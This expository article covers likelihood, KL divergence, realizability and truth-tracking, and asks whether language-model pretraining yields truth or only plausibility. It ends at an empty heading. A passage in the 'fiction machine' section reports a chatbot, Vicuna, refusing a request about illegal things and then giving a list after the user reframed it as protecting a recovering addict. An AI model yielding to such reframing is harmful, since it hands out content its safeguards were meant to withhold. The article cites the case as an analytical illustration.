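# Likelihood and realizability as criteria for inference that tracks the truth

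## Likelihood, plausibility, realizability and truth-tracking explained

Maximum likelihood is a method for choosing among statistical models. From a set of candidates, it selects the model under which the observations are most probable. Biologists use it to reconstruct family trees of species, and engineers use it to build large language models, the programs behind chatbots. In pretraining, the long first phase of building a language model, engineers adjust the model to make a huge body of text as probable as they can. Statisticians and philosophers have long asked whether a method with that aim leads to true conclusions or only to output that resembles its data, and language models have made the question practical. Realizability is a different criterion that concerns what could be the case at all, and researchers use the word for more than one thing.

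### Likelihood and the probability of a hypothesis

In everyday English "likely" and "probable" mean the same thing, but in statistics the likelihood of a hypothesis H is the probability of the observed evidence E if H is true, written p(E | H). Suppose someone flips a coin ten times and gets seven heads and three tails in a particular order. If the coin is fair, the probability of that exact sequence is (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.00098. If the coin lands heads 70% of the time, the probability is 0.7⁷ × 0.3³, or about 0.0022. These are the likelihoods of the two hypotheses. The sequence is more probable with a 70% rate of heads than with any other rate, so 70% is the maximum-likelihood estimate.

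Both numbers are probabilities of the sequence given each hypothesis, not probabilities of the hypotheses themselves. The hypothesis that a conjurer fixed this exact sequence in advance gives the sequence a probability of 1, the highest possible likelihood, but hardly anyone would believe the hypothesis for that reason.

To get from the likelihood to the probability of the hypothesis one needs a prior, the probability of H before the evidence came in. Bayes's formula combines the two:

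p(H | E) = p(E | H) × p(H) / p(E)

The left-hand side is the posterior probability. Vassend (2018), in *A Verisimilitude Framework for Inductive Inference, With an Application to Phylogenetics*, explains that Bayesians take this step, while likelihoodists stop at comparing likelihoods. Likelihoodists rely on the Law of Likelihood, under which evidence favours one hypothesis over another if and only if the first gives the evidence a higher probability. Vassend points out that even likelihoodists do not treat the likelihood as a measure of how credible a hypothesis is in itself.

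Likelihood and posterior probability can differ greatly, as a medical test shows. Suppose that 1 person in 1,000 has a certain disease, and that a test comes out positive for 99% of the people who have it and 5% of those who do not. If a randomly chosen patient tests positive, the likelihoods favour illness by 0.99 to 0.05, or 19.8 to 1. In a population of 100,000, 99 of the 100 people with the disease test positive, as do 4,995 of the 99,900 without it. Only 99 of the 5,094 people who test positive are ill, so the posterior probability of illness is about 2%. A doctor who chose by maximum likelihood alone would declare all 5,094 ill and be wrong about 4,995 of them.

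We can also ask the cruder question of whether each hypothesis is possible at all. In one sense of the word, a hypothesis is realizable if it conflicts with no observation and no accepted constraint. Both hypotheses are realizable here. The patient could be ill, but could also be healthy, because healthy people sometimes test positive. If the test never gave false positives, a positive result would rule out the hypothesis that the patient is healthy.

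The likelihood shows which hypothesis the result favours and by how much, the posterior combines this with the prior to show what to believe, and realizability shows what is still possible. More evidence changes them at different rates. If the patient tests positive three times and the tests' errors are independent, the likelihoods favour illness by about 7,760 to 1 and the posterior probability of illness rises to about 89%. Health is still realizable, since about one healthy person in 8,000 would get three false positives in a row.

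### Log-loss and KL divergence

A language model takes in text and gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). *Against All Likelihood* (Lopez-Paz, 2026) calls maximum likelihood the dominant training principle for such models. Engineers usually describe the same procedure as minimising the average log-loss, or cross-entropy. The log-loss on one token is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next.

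Lopez-Paz calculates the loss for a few example probabilities in a choice between two options, using natural logarithms. A model that gives the correct option a probability of 0.99 has a loss of 0.01, while one that gives it 0.01 has a loss of 4.6, so the loss is large for confident mistakes. Lowering the probability from 0.51 to 0.49 raises the loss only from 0.67 to 0.71, even though the model then prefers the wrong option.

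Two lines of algebra show that minimising average log-loss on a text is maximum likelihood. Let the text consist of n tokens, x₁ to xₙ:

p(x₁…xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁…xₙ₋₁)

average log-loss = −(1/n) Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁…xₜ₋₁) = −(1/n) log p(x₁…xₙ)

The top line is the chain rule of probability, and taking logarithms turns its product into the sum below. Since n is the same for every model, the model with the lowest average log-loss is the one that gives the whole text the highest probability. If three successive tokens get probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, the whole text has probability 0.1. The three losses are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, and their sum, 2.30, is −log 0.1.

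Even a perfect model has some log-loss on ordinary text, because people do not write predictably. What one can compare is the excess. Call the distribution that the data come from P and the model's distribution Q. The average extra log-loss from predicting with Q when the data come from P is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

KL(P‖Q) = Σₓ P(x) log [P(x) / Q(x)]

Suppose a source emits "yes" nine times in ten and "no" otherwise. A model with exactly those probabilities has an average log-loss of 0.325, while a model that gives each answer a probability of 0.5 has an average log-loss of 0.693. The difference, 0.368, is the KL divergence from the source to the second model. KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are the same, and it is not symmetric. If the source emits each answer half the time and the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9, the divergence is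 0.511. The divergence is infinite if the model gives zero probability to an answer the source can produce. Models fitted by minimizing log-loss therefore tend to spread some probability over everything in their data, which Lopez-Paz calls by its usual name, "mode-covering".

The unavoidable part of the expected log-loss depends only on the source, so lowering that loss is the same as lowering the KL divergence from the source to the model. Consistency theorems give conditions under which the method converges to the source as the sample grows.

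For a language model, P is a distribution of text. Output that matches it well is plausible, meaning that it resembles what the training data or their source would contain, whether or not it is true. Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, gives the case of a citation that a model generates from textual pattern alone. The citation may be correct, but only the conventions of the genre have shaped it, not a record of publications. Vassend, like many writers on Bayesian inference, instead applies "plausible" to hypotheses with a high posterior probability. The two uses can be confused, but an invented citation can look exactly like a real one even when a librarian who has searched the catalogue assigns a posterior near zero to the hypothesis that it is real.

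### Two standards for tracking the truth

A lucky guess can be true, so truth-tracking has to mean more than being right. Philosophers have made the idea precise in two main ways, one for single beliefs and one for methods.

The account for single beliefs comes from Robert Nozick. Nozick (1981), in *Philosophical Explanations*, starts from the observation that believing a fact is not identical with the fact, so that intermediate links have to connect the two. His conditions concern how well those links work. Becker and Black, in *The resilience of sensitivity*, state them as a pair of conditionals about a person who believes some proposition p:

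- Variation: if p were false, the person would not believe p.
- Adherence: if p were true, the person would believe p.

A belief that meets both conditions "tracks" the truth. These conditions concern situations close to the actual one, so variation depends on what the person would believe if p were false and everything else changed as little as possible. Most later authors discuss only variation, which they call "sensitivity".

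Return to the disease. A doctor who never tests anyone and pronounces every patient healthy is right 999 times in 1,000. Her belief about any given patient has a probability of 99.9%, and it tracks nothing, because she would have believed the same had the patient been ill. A colleague who relies on a negative test result is in a better position: had the patient been ill, the test would almost certainly have come out positive and he would have believed otherwise. High probability and truth-tracking can therefore come apart even for a belief that is true. (Doctors also speak of a test's "sensitivity", by which they mean the 99% detection rate. Here the two uses nearly meet, and the philosopher Sherrilyn Roush has in fact rebuilt Nozick's condition out of conditional probabilities.)

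The account has drawn heavy criticism, which Becker and Black survey. The best-known objection concerns what follows from what one knows. A person looking at a table may track the fact that a table is there, which implies that no demon is deceiving her into seeing a table where there is none. But if a demon were deceiving her, she would still believe that he was not, so she fails to track a simple consequence of something she does track. Logical truths raise another difficulty because they are false in no possible situation, so there is no case in which to check whether the person would stop believing them. Some critics prefer a condition called safety, which requires p to be true in all or most of the close situations in which the person believes it.

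Reynolds uses "truth-tracking" more loosely, for patterned support that makes it reasonable to expect a system to get things right, and he allows it to come in degrees. He compares two sources of the sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead". One is a calibrated laboratory instrument, with logs and reference standards that can expose an error. The other is a model trained only on text, which produces the sentence because such figures suit the genre. The sentence has the same meaning and truth conditions in both cases.

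Formal learning theory, a branch of mathematics and philosophy, judges methods by how they perform over time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) calls a method reliable if it eventually settles on the right answer whatever observations the world provides. The entry's opening example is an ornithologist who examines ravens one at a time to find out whether all of them are black. After seeing one black raven, a bold ornithologist conjectures that they all are. She switches to the right answer if a raven of another colour turns up, and if none ever does, she has been right from the start, at least about the observed ravens. A sceptical ornithologist refuses to go beyond the evidence, so his method fails if all the ravens are black, because he never gives an answer.

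The bold method offers no certainty at any given time. In William James's phrase, which the entry quotes, "no bell tolls" when inquiry has reached the truth. After fifty black ravens, the bold ornithologist believes that all ravens are black, and she would still believe it if the only exception lived in a forest she had not yet visited. Her belief today fails Nozick's variation condition although her method converges, so the two standards give different results. Knowledge by generalisation from cases is one of the topics on which critics have challenged Nozick most strongly.

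What a method should converge to depends on the question. *Scientific Realism vs. Anti-Realism* (2024) compares data science to a consulting service for scientists. The service judges a method by whether it can find or approximate the true answer to a client's question across a range of possible worlds. It recommends the statistician Hirotugu Akaike's criterion to clients who want the model with the most predictive power, and a criterion that puts more weight on simplicity to clients who want to know which model is true.

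### Realizable classes and realizable hypotheses

In machine learning, realizability is usually a property of a set of hypotheses and the process that generates the data. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) gives the textbook definition, which is that the set contains a hypothesis whose true error, over the whole distribution of cases, is zero. In the book's running example, someone learns to predict from a papaya's colour and softness whether it will be tasty. If some rectangle in the plane of colour and softness encloses all the tasty papayas and no others, the class of rectangles is realizable. If two papayas of the same colour and softness can taste different, no rule based on those two features is always right, and the assumption fails.

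For hypotheses that assign probabilities, the corresponding condition is that one of them is the true process. *Embedded World-Models* (2018), an essay by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expresses this in Bayesian terms as the condition that the prior gives nonzero probability to the environment that generates the observations. Game theorists say that such a prior has a "grain of truth". If the true process is not among the hypotheses, the model is misspecified.

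The other use applies to a single hypothesis or answer, which is realizable if it could hold given all the evidence and constraints. For example, a sudoku with exactly one solution may have an empty cell where neither a 4 nor a 7 clashes with the row, column or box, but only one of them allows the grid to be completed. Only that digit is realizable, though it can take a lot of work to find out which one it is. Formal learning theory calls the same idea consistency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines a hypothesis as "consistent" with a finite set of observations if it is correct for some complete sequence of data that begins with them.

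"Realizable" has no single settled usage. *No-Regret Language Generation* (2026), a theoretical paper on systems that learn to produce valid strings from examples, applies the term to the data. A sequence of examples is realizable when some language in a given collection contains all of them. This is again a relation of fit between hypothesis and evidence, but here the term describes the evidence.

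It matters whether "realizable" describes a class or a single hypothesis, because a class can fail to be realizable while its members remain so. For example, the class of all coins with a constant chance of heads and independent flips does not include a machine that strictly alternates heads and tails, so the class is not realizable when the machine produces the data. But a fair coin can produce the machine's first six flips with a probability of 1 in 64, and any longer run with a smaller but positive probability. The fair-coin hypothesis is therefore realizable even though it is false, and no finite run of the machine rules it out.

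Without noise, the two uses are linked, because a class that contains the truth always has the truth among its realizable hypotheses. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David note this right after their definition. If a rule has zero error over the whole distribution, then with probability 1 it has zero error on any sample from it, so no observation can eliminate the rule. But a rule can fit a sample without being true. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David call a sample "misleading" when a bad rule happens to fit it perfectly. A rule that misclassifies one papaya in ten has a 0.9⁵⁰ chance, about half a percent, of correctly classifying fifty papayas picked at random.

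When the data are noisy, whether the best hypothesis avoids elimination depends on the kind of hypotheses being considered. A fixed rule about papayas is eliminated by its first wrong prediction, and if fruit that look and feel alike can taste different, even the best available rule will sooner or later make one. A hypothesis that states probabilities is eliminated only by an event to which it gives probability zero. The true hypothesis is then never eliminated, but neither are most of its competitors, which is why the positive test ruled out neither health nor illness.

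## The case for likelihood as a route to truth

Suppose a coin either is fair or lands heads 60% of the time. No number of tosses can rule out either hypothesis, but likelihood can still distinguish between them. Defenders of likelihood argue that, under conditions they can state exactly, the true hypothesis ends up with a higher likelihood than its rivals, and that a method with this property tracks the truth in the long-run sense of formal learning theory.

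### How the true hypothesis gains on its rivals

Suppose the coin's true rate of heads is 0.6 and the only rival hypothesis is that the coin is fair. Each head multiplies the ratio of the two likelihoods by 0.6/0.5, or 1.2, and each tail multiplies it by 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. On a logarithmic scale, a head adds 0.182 and a tail subtracts 0.223. Heads come up 60% of the time, so the average change per toss is

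0.6 × log 1.2 + 0.4 × log 0.8 ≈ 0.0201

This is the KL divergence from the true coin to the fair one, measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. After 500 tosses the expected log ratio is about 10.07, which corresponds to odds of roughly 23,600 to 1 in favour of the truth. These are also the posterior odds for someone who initially thought the two hypotheses equally probable.

Individual runs vary a good deal around that figure. The log ratio after 500 tosses has a standard deviation of about 4.4, so odds of 280 to 1 or of 2 million to 1 would be unremarkable. The fair coin has the higher likelihood in a little over 1% of runs after 500 tosses, and in about 18% after 100. Evidence also accumulates more slowly when the hypotheses are more similar. If the true rate of heads were 0.51, each toss would add only 0.0002 nats on average, and the expected log ratio would take 50,000 tosses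 to reach 10.

The same reasoning works for any independent observations x₁ to xₙ from a true distribution P and any rival Q. By the law of large numbers, an average over many independent draws converges to its expected value, so

(1/n) Σᵢ log [P(xᵢ) / Q(xᵢ)] → KL(P‖Q)

It remains to show that the limit is positive whenever Q differs from P. For any positive number r, log r is at most r − 1, and the two are equal only when r is 1. Putting Q(x)/P(x) in place of r and averaging over P gives

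−KL(P‖Q) = Σₓ P(x) log [Q(x) / P(x)] ≤ Σₓ P(x) [Q(x) / P(x) − 1] ≤ 0

The last step holds because the probabilities in Q sum to at most 1. Both sides equal zero only if Q gives every outcome the same probability as P. For any other Q, the total log ratio grows roughly in proportion to the number of observations.

The first theorem in the Encyclopedia of Statistical Sciences' *Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2006) is that the truth has a higher likelihood than any given rival with probability tending to 1 as the sample grows. If there are finitely many hypotheses, it follows that the maximum-likelihood estimate is consistent, meaning that it converges to the truth.

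The theorem requires the hypotheses to be identifiable. Suppose that in each second a particle reaches a detector with probability a, and that the detector registers an arriving particle with probability b. The probability of a click in each second is then ab. It is 60% whether a = 0.8 and b = 0.75 or a = 0.75 and b = 0.8. The KL divergence between these two hypotheses is zero, and no number of observations can distinguish them.

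### Wald's theorem

Most statistical models contain infinitely many hypotheses, such as every rate of heads between 0 and 1. It is then not enough that the truth eventually overtakes each rival, because at every sample size there may be some rival that it has not overtaken yet. The statistician Abraham Wald dealt with this problem in 1949. Wellner (2001), in *Revision of Section 4.4*, a set of course notes, gives a version of his theorem for independent observations from one of the distributions in the model, so realizability is part of the set-up. There are five further conditions:

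- The set of parameter values is compact, which for ordinary numerical parameters means closed and bounded.
- The probability of any given observation never drops suddenly at a parameter value to below its limit at neighbouring values.
- The amount by which any hypothesis can outscore the truth on an observation, in log-likelihood, has a bound that is the same for all hypotheses and finite on average.
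- A technical condition ensures that the probabilities in the proof exist.
- Different parameter values imply different distributions, so the model is identifiable.

Under these conditions the maximum-likelihood estimate converges to the true parameter value with probability 1. To prove it, Wellner considers all the hypotheses that lie at least some fixed distance from the truth, where the distance can be as small as one likes. Because of compactness, finitely many small neighbourhoods cover these hypotheses. For each neighbourhood one can construct an imaginary competitor whose score on each observation matches the best score of any hypothesis there. If the neighbourhoods are small enough, even these competitors score worse than the truth on average. Since there are finitely many competitors, after some number of observations N the truth has a higher likelihood than every hypothesis in the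 distant region. The maximum-likelihood estimate always has at least as high a likelihood as the truth, so after N it must lie within the fixed distance of the truth.

The theorem sets no limit on N, which depends on the unknown truth and on which sample happens to be drawn. The Encyclopedia of Statistical Sciences notes that little can be said in general about small samples. It adds that typical models often violate the compactness condition and the bound on log-likelihoods, although later researchers relaxed Wald's requirements. For models in which the likelihood varies smoothly, a stronger result shows that statisticians can find estimates, usually the maximum-likelihood ones, whose errors in large samples are about as small as those of any well-behaved method.

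Outside these conditions, maximum likelihood can fail even when the truth is in the model. In one of the Encyclopedia's examples, the data come from a mixture of two bell curves with unknown centres and widths. If one curve is centred exactly on an observation and its width shrinks towards zero, the likelihood rises without limit, because the other curve still covers the rest of the data. The likelihood therefore has no maximum, and anyone who tries to maximize it ends up with an absurd description of the source.

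*The typicality principle and its implications for statistics and data science* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) discusses a second failure, the Neyman–Scott problem. Suppose a laboratory weighs each of many objects twice to estimate the error variance of its scale. The maximum-likelihood estimate of each object's weight is the mean of its two readings. That mean always fits the readings at least as well as the true weight does, so the scale looks more precise than it is, and the estimated variance converges to half the true value. Weighing more objects does not help, because each one adds another unknown weight.

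Jiang and colleagues quote the mathematician Lucien Le Cam, who wrote in 1960 that maximum likelihood is justifiable only for families of distributions that are "extremely regular". A defender can reply that statisticians understand these failures well enough to repair them. The laboratory, for example, could apply maximum likelihood to the differences between paired readings. Their distribution depends only on the scale, and the estimate then converges to the right value. But this repair comes from knowing how the model is built, and the laboratory could not have detected the problem from the size of the likelihood.

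### When different forecasters come to agree

A theorem published by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins in 1962 does not need most of these conditions, because it concerns true predictions rather than the true hypothesis. Suppose a forecaster updates by Bayes's formula as the data come in, and she gives positive probability to every event that has positive probability under the true process, a condition called absolute continuity. Then, with probability 1, her probabilities for the entire future converge to the true ones in total variation distance. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event.

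QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions* proves the theorem by following the likelihood ratio between the truth and the forecaster. Under the forecaster's probabilities, the ratio's expected value after the next observation equals its present value, like a gambler's fortune in a fair game. Because the ratio also can never fall below zero, it must settle down, and absolute continuity ensures that it settles at a positive, finite value. Once it has almost stopped moving, no future event can change it much, so the forecaster's probabilities for future events must be nearly the same as the true ones.

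A prior with a grain of truth meets the condition. If the forecaster gives the true process a prior probability w > 0, her overall probability for any event is at least w times the true one. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) applies Blackwell and Dubins's theorem to Bayesian mixtures in this way. Even a poor prior does limited harm, because the forecaster's total log-loss over the whole future exceeds that of the true process by at most −log w. If w is one in a million, the excess is at most 13.8 nats.

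*Discrete MDL Predicts in Total Variation* (2009) notes that the Bayesian result does not require independent observations, a process that is stable over time or identifiable hypotheses. If two hypotheses make the same predictions forever, the forecaster can remain undecided between them without predicting any worse. The paper proves a similar result for methods that predict with a single hypothesis, provided the truth is one of a countable list. One such method picks the hypothesis with the highest posterior probability, and another picks the one that gives the shortest combined description of hypothesis and data.

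Maximum likelihood without a prior lacks this guarantee. Suppose the list contains the true coin and, for every finite sequence of tosses, a conjurer who fixed that sequence in advance and will produce only heads afterwards. Whatever the tosses have been, some conjurer gives them a probability of 1, so maximum likelihood selects that conjurer and predicts heads forever. A prior prevents this because its probabilities must sum to 1. With infinitely many conjurers on the list, those that match long sequences must have very low priors.

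The theorem does not give a rate of convergence. QuantEcon simulates two people who watch the same coin, which lands heads 65% of the time, and who initially give heads probabilities of 0.11 and 0.89. After 600 tosses, their probabilities for the next toss differ by about 0.01, but the total variation distance between their probability distributions over all future tosses is still 0.23. By QuantEcon's approximation, reducing that distance to 0.01 would take about 340,000 tosses.

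Absolute continuity is also a stricter condition than it looks. The two people in the simulation spread their prior probability continuously over all rates of heads, so each gives probability zero to a long-run frequency of exactly 0.65. The theorem therefore does not cover this coin, and QuantEcon needs a different theorem to explain why the two come to agree. But *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) proves that absolute continuity is essentially necessary for this kind of convergence. QuantEcon describes pairs of forecasters who agree about which finite sequences are possible but remain at the maximum distance from each other forever.

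Likelihood also can't distinguish between hypotheses that differ only about things nobody observes. A gambler who always plays the left-hand of two slot machines will learn how often it pays out, but he will see the same data whether the right-hand machine pays out 10% or 90% of the time. His opinion of the right-hand machine would be the same either way, so it fails Nozick's variation condition even if he perfectly predicts what he will see. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) shows how far the guarantee extends for an agent that chooses its own actions. Predictions about the agent's actual policy converge with probability 1, and so do predictions about another policy on occasions when the agent has at least some fixed chance of imitating it. To learn about the right-hand machine, the gambler has to keep trying it now and then.

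### Log-loss and honest probabilities

A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster minimises her expected loss by stating the probabilities she really holds. Log-loss is proper because KL divergence is never negative. If her real probabilities are P and she announces Q, her expected loss under P is higher by KL(P‖Q) than if she had announced P, and this difference is zero only when Q equals P.

Suppose a forecaster thinks the chance of rain is 0.7. Announcing 0.7 gives her an expected log-loss of 0.611, while 0.9 gives 0.765 and 0.5 gives 0.693. If she is instead scored by the absolute difference between the forecast and the outcome, with rain counting as 1 and no rain as 0, an honest forecast has an expected loss of 0.42 and a forecast of 1 has an expected loss of 0.30, so she has a reason to exaggerate.

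For a model fitted to data, the frequencies in the source replace the forecaster's real beliefs. If 70 out of 100 patients with the same record turn out to be ill, a model minimises its expected loss by giving such patients a 0.7 probability of illness. Defenders of likelihood can therefore argue that the method does not push a model towards overconfidence, at least when it minimises expected loss. How close a trained language model comes to that optimum has to be measured. Squared error is also a proper score, so propriety alone is not a reason to prefer likelihood.

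### The argument from scale

Advocates of large language models make the bolder claim that a model that predicts enough varied text must represent the causes of the text. The objects, events and people that writers describe leave regularities in the text. A model with limited capacity cannot store every sentence it might have to continue, so they argue that the most efficient way to predict well across many contexts is to represent whatever produced the regularities.

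Addition shows why the argument is appealing. A model could memorise the sums of all 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers, but it would need a separate entry for each pair and would fail on pairs it had not seen. A procedure for adding takes far less room and works for all of them. As the variety of sums in the text grows, memorising them takes more room, while the procedure stays the same size. A shortcut such as guessing a common number produces a large log-loss wherever the guess is wrong.

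The word "must" is too strong, however. The preference for a compact procedure comes from limited capacity, or from some other preference for simplicity, not from likelihood, as the conjurers show. Getting a fact right also reduces the loss by an amount that depends on how often the fact affects the text. If it affects one token in a million, a model that gives the correct token a probability of one half loses 0.69 nats at that token but less than a millionth of a nat per token on average. Even with unlimited text, a low loss can favour the true causes only over causes that would have produced different text.

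### What predictive success supports

Philosophers of science have debated much the same inference under the name of the No Miracle Argument. Hilary Putnam, who gave it its usual form in 1975, held that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least approximately true. Fatollahi (2023), in *Akaike and the No Miracle Argument for Scientific Realism*, concludes that for the argument to work, calling a successful theory "approximately true" would have to mean that its predictive claims are close to the truth in KL divergence.

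Fatollahi argues that closeness to the truth in KL divergence is enough to explain a theory's predictive success. A theory that is close in this sense has nearly the highest expected predictive accuracy possible, so we should expect it to have a good record. If it were not close, a long run of accurate predictions would be an improbable coincidence. This conclusion helps defenders of likelihood, because their method aims at low KL divergence. The conclusion also goes beyond fit to past data, since predictive claims can concern phenomena that are too small or too far away for anyone to observe.

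But closeness in KL divergence is always relative to a range of conditions. Newtonian mechanics was extremely accurate at the speeds and sizes that nineteenth-century physicists could study, but was later found to fail outside that range. In Fatollahi's simplest example, y = x and y = sin x nearly coincide when x is close to zero. Suppose that measurements of y have a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. At x = 0.1, it would take about 700 million observations to bring the expected log-likelihood ratio between the two laws to 10. A single observation at x = 3 adds about 4 on average. This is why the argument from scale requires varied text, not just a lot of it.

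Even closeness over the whole range would leave much of a theory's structure open. Newton objected to vortex theories of gravity because vortices would act on the surfaces of planets and not on their whole mass. For a time he favoured an ether that penetrated the planets, which fits a force proportional to the cube of a planet's radius. Fatollahi imagines that the best law had a slightly different exponent or a tiny extra term. This law could be arbitrarily close to the original in KL divergence, but the ether explanation would no longer fit it. Similarly, if two separate causes each add a wave to a signal, a polynomial can approximate the sum extremely well without any sign of two causes.

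Fatollahi argues that scientists tend to replace theories with simpler ones that fit the data at least as well, and that this practice leads towards lower KL divergence whether or not the theories' basic picture of the world is true. This is his reply to realists, who ask why our theories would be close to the truth in KL divergence if that picture were wrong. He admits that it does not explain why scientists had any good candidates to choose from. That may be a brute fact, or evolution may have favoured concepts that are useful for prediction, but once the predictions were right, a true picture of what exists would not have helped survival any further. He allows that predictive success is some evidence for a theory's deeper commitments, though not proof. On this reasoning, a language model's low loss shows that its predictions are close to the source over the kinds of text tested, but only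 suggests that the model represents the world behind the text.

### Selecting for prediction or for truth

Fatollahi's reply relies on Akaike's work on a problem that raw likelihood cannot solve. When one family of hypotheses contains another, the larger family always fits the data at least as well. A parabola can follow a set of points at least as closely as a straight line, even if the true relation is linear, because it can bend to fit some of the noise. Statisticians therefore subtract a penalty from the maximum log-likelihood, log L, that depends on the number of adjustable parameters, k. The two best-known rules are the Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), here in the form that Fatollahi uses, where n is the number of observations and a higher score is better:

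AIC = log L − k

BIC = log L − (k/2) log n

Akaike proved that, under fairly general conditions and for large samples, a model's AIC score equals on average the log-likelihood that the fitted model would have on a new sample of the same size. AIC therefore estimates the fitted model's KL divergence from the truth, up to a constant that is the same for all models. BIC approximates the log-probability of the data under the model as a whole. Combined with prior probabilities, it can be used to compare how probable the models are.

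With 1,000 observations, an extra parameter must raise the log-likelihood by more than 1 to improve the AIC score and by more than 3.45 to improve the BIC score. If the parameter is useless, noise will still push it past the AIC threshold about 16% of the time, and more data do not reduce that percentage. For BIC, the chance is about 0.9% with 1,000 observations and 0.02% with a million. A statistician who uses AIC can therefore keep choosing a parabola when the true relationship is a straight line, although the unnecessary coefficient shrinks towards zero as data accumulate and does little harm to predictions.

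In *Scientific Realism vs. Anti-Realism*, Hanti Lin recommends AIC for prediction and BIC for finding the true model. Users of both want a true answer, but to different questions: which model predicts best, and which model is true. Lin judges methods by the best kind of convergence to the true answer that is possible given the question and the background assumptions. If one of the models is true and the question is which one, BIC's probability of selecting it converges to 1, while AIC's can remain below 1.

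Whether AIC or BIC is better for choosing a predictive model depends on whether the class is realizable. Lin cites a 1981 proof by Ritei Shibata that AIC achieves the best rate of convergence when none of the candidate models is true, for example when the candidates are polynomials and the true curve is not. Jun Shao showed in 1997 that BIC is the better choice, even for prediction, if one of the candidates is true. A client who does not know whether any candidate is true has no clear recommendation, and statisticians have looked for rules that would do well in both cases.

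Yuhong Yang proved in 2005 that no rule can fully combine the two strengths. Any rule whose probability of selecting the true model converges to 1 must, in the worst case, estimate the underlying curve at a slower rate than the best achievable. BIC's penalty shows why. With 1,000 observations, BIC will miss a real effect at least half the time if leaving it out lowers the expected log-likelihood of a new sample of that size by no more than about 3.45 nats. Estimating one needless parameter lowers it by only about 0.5 nats. With a million observations, the 3.45-nat threshold rises to about 6.9, while the loss from a needless parameter stays at about 0.5. To stop selecting needless parameters altogether, a rule must raise its threshold in this way as data accumulate, so it will miss real effects that a rule built for prediction would have kept.

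## The case that likelihood delivers only plausibility

The theorems about maximum likelihood concern convergence to the source of the data. A language model's data come from people, who write novels, advertisements and honest mistakes as well as accurate reports. Critics of likelihood can therefore accept all the theorems. They argue that a model that has converged on human writing has learned what people write, not necessarily what is true.

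### The fiction machine

Bottou and Schölkopf (2023), in *Borges and AI*, make this argument with imagery from Jorge Luis Borges, whose stories feature endless books and libraries. They imagine a collection of every text, written or not, that a human being could read and at least superficially understand. Someone types a few words on a paper tape. An apparatus picks a random place in the collection where those words occur and prints on the tape the word that follows them there. It then repeats this with each longer string. Bottou and Schölkopf call this a perfect language model. Adding a special word that hands the turn to the user makes it a chatbot.

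Every word on the tape narrows the range of texts that could continue it. If the tape opens with a client climbing the stairs in Baker Street, the next lines must fit Sherlock Holmes and his London. Bottou and Schölkopf call this constraint narrative necessity, and they regard the ability to recognise it as a kind of knowledge distinct from the truth. For example, the machine must correctly identify a Juliet as the teenage heroine or a neighbour who loves cats, because the rest of the text depends on it. But what is true in a story need not be true in the world. When the story needs a fact, the machine either takes one from its training texts, which may be wrong, or invents one, which may happen to be right. Bottou and Schölkopf call these inventions confabulations, though engineers call them hallucinations. On their account, the machine produces confabulations in the same way as everything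 else.

The argument works for the imagined machine. If the tape reads "The morning train to Lyon leaves at", the collection contains continuations with every possible departure time. All of them read well, and nothing in the machine favours the correct one. But a real model learns from texts that people wrote, and many of those people gave a departure time because they had looked it up. If the correct time therefore appears more often than any other, maximum likelihood gives it a higher probability.

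The words "at random" hide this difference. No way of picking from an infinite collection gives every text the same chance, since infinitely many equal chances add up to either zero or infinity. Someone has to decide how often each text comes up, and the connection between the machine's output and the truth depends on that decision. In the abstract of a later talk, Bottou lists among the open questions how to define the machine more rigorously and whether people could use it to make inferences about our world.

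Nozick's variation condition helps separate the cases. If the French government had settled in Lyon, people would have written that Lyon was the capital of France, and a model trained on their texts would complete the sentence with "Lyon". Its answer depends on the fact through what people wrote. Reynolds's invented citation does not depend on a fact in this way. So the argument establishes that a perfect fit to text does not guarantee truth, but not that a well-fitted model's output is unconnected with the truth.

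A conversation can also lead a model away from facts it would otherwise reproduce. Bottou and Schölkopf describe a user who writes like a professor correcting a mediocre student. The plausible continuation is a mediocre student's reply, so the machine makes mistakes that justify that tone. They also print a 2023 exchange in which the chatbot Vicuna refused to say where a man named Jack could find illegal things. When the user said that Jack was a recovering addict who needed to know which places to avoid, Vicuna supplied a list. This single exchange is little evidence about later systems, but it illustrates how changing the story can change the output.

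Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms*, looked for storytelling mechanisms in three models, GPT-2-Small, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They found components whose activity correlates with narrativity, the degree to which a text has the properties of a story. When they switched off selected sets of these components, the models' predictions worsened more on story-like texts than on others, and their freely generated text became less story-like. If the same components also helped produce invented facts, switching them off should have clearly affected results on confabulation and hallucination benchmarks, but the results were mixed. This is a weak test of Bottou and Schölkopf's thesis, because by narrative necessity they mean whatever a text of any kind requires, even a web page or a computer program.

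### What invention is good for

In *The Fiction Machine*, Bottou and Schölkopf (2025) call making things up key to intelligence and complain that engineers focus on hallucinations and ignore its value. They argue that to understand why a historical battle went as it did, one has to ask what would have happened if the general had chosen differently or the weather had been milder. People can rarely answer from experience, so they draw on what they have read about battles, including fictional ones. Bottou and Schölkopf conclude that we ourselves are fiction machines.

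The example is a good one because claims about causes, like Nozick's variation condition, involve cases that did not happen. But an imagined battle helps a historian only if it gets the causes right. A story in which rain ruins the gunpowder and the cavalry wins may be gripping whether or not rain had that effect on those guns.

Bottou and Schölkopf accept that people will often need to check the stories. They suggest building separate "verification machines" to compare the stories with train timetables and other facts. They also say that in science, formulating theories must remain distinct from trying to refute them by experiment. They leave open whether there is a middle ground between machines that produce stories and machines that verify them.

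### Improbable truths

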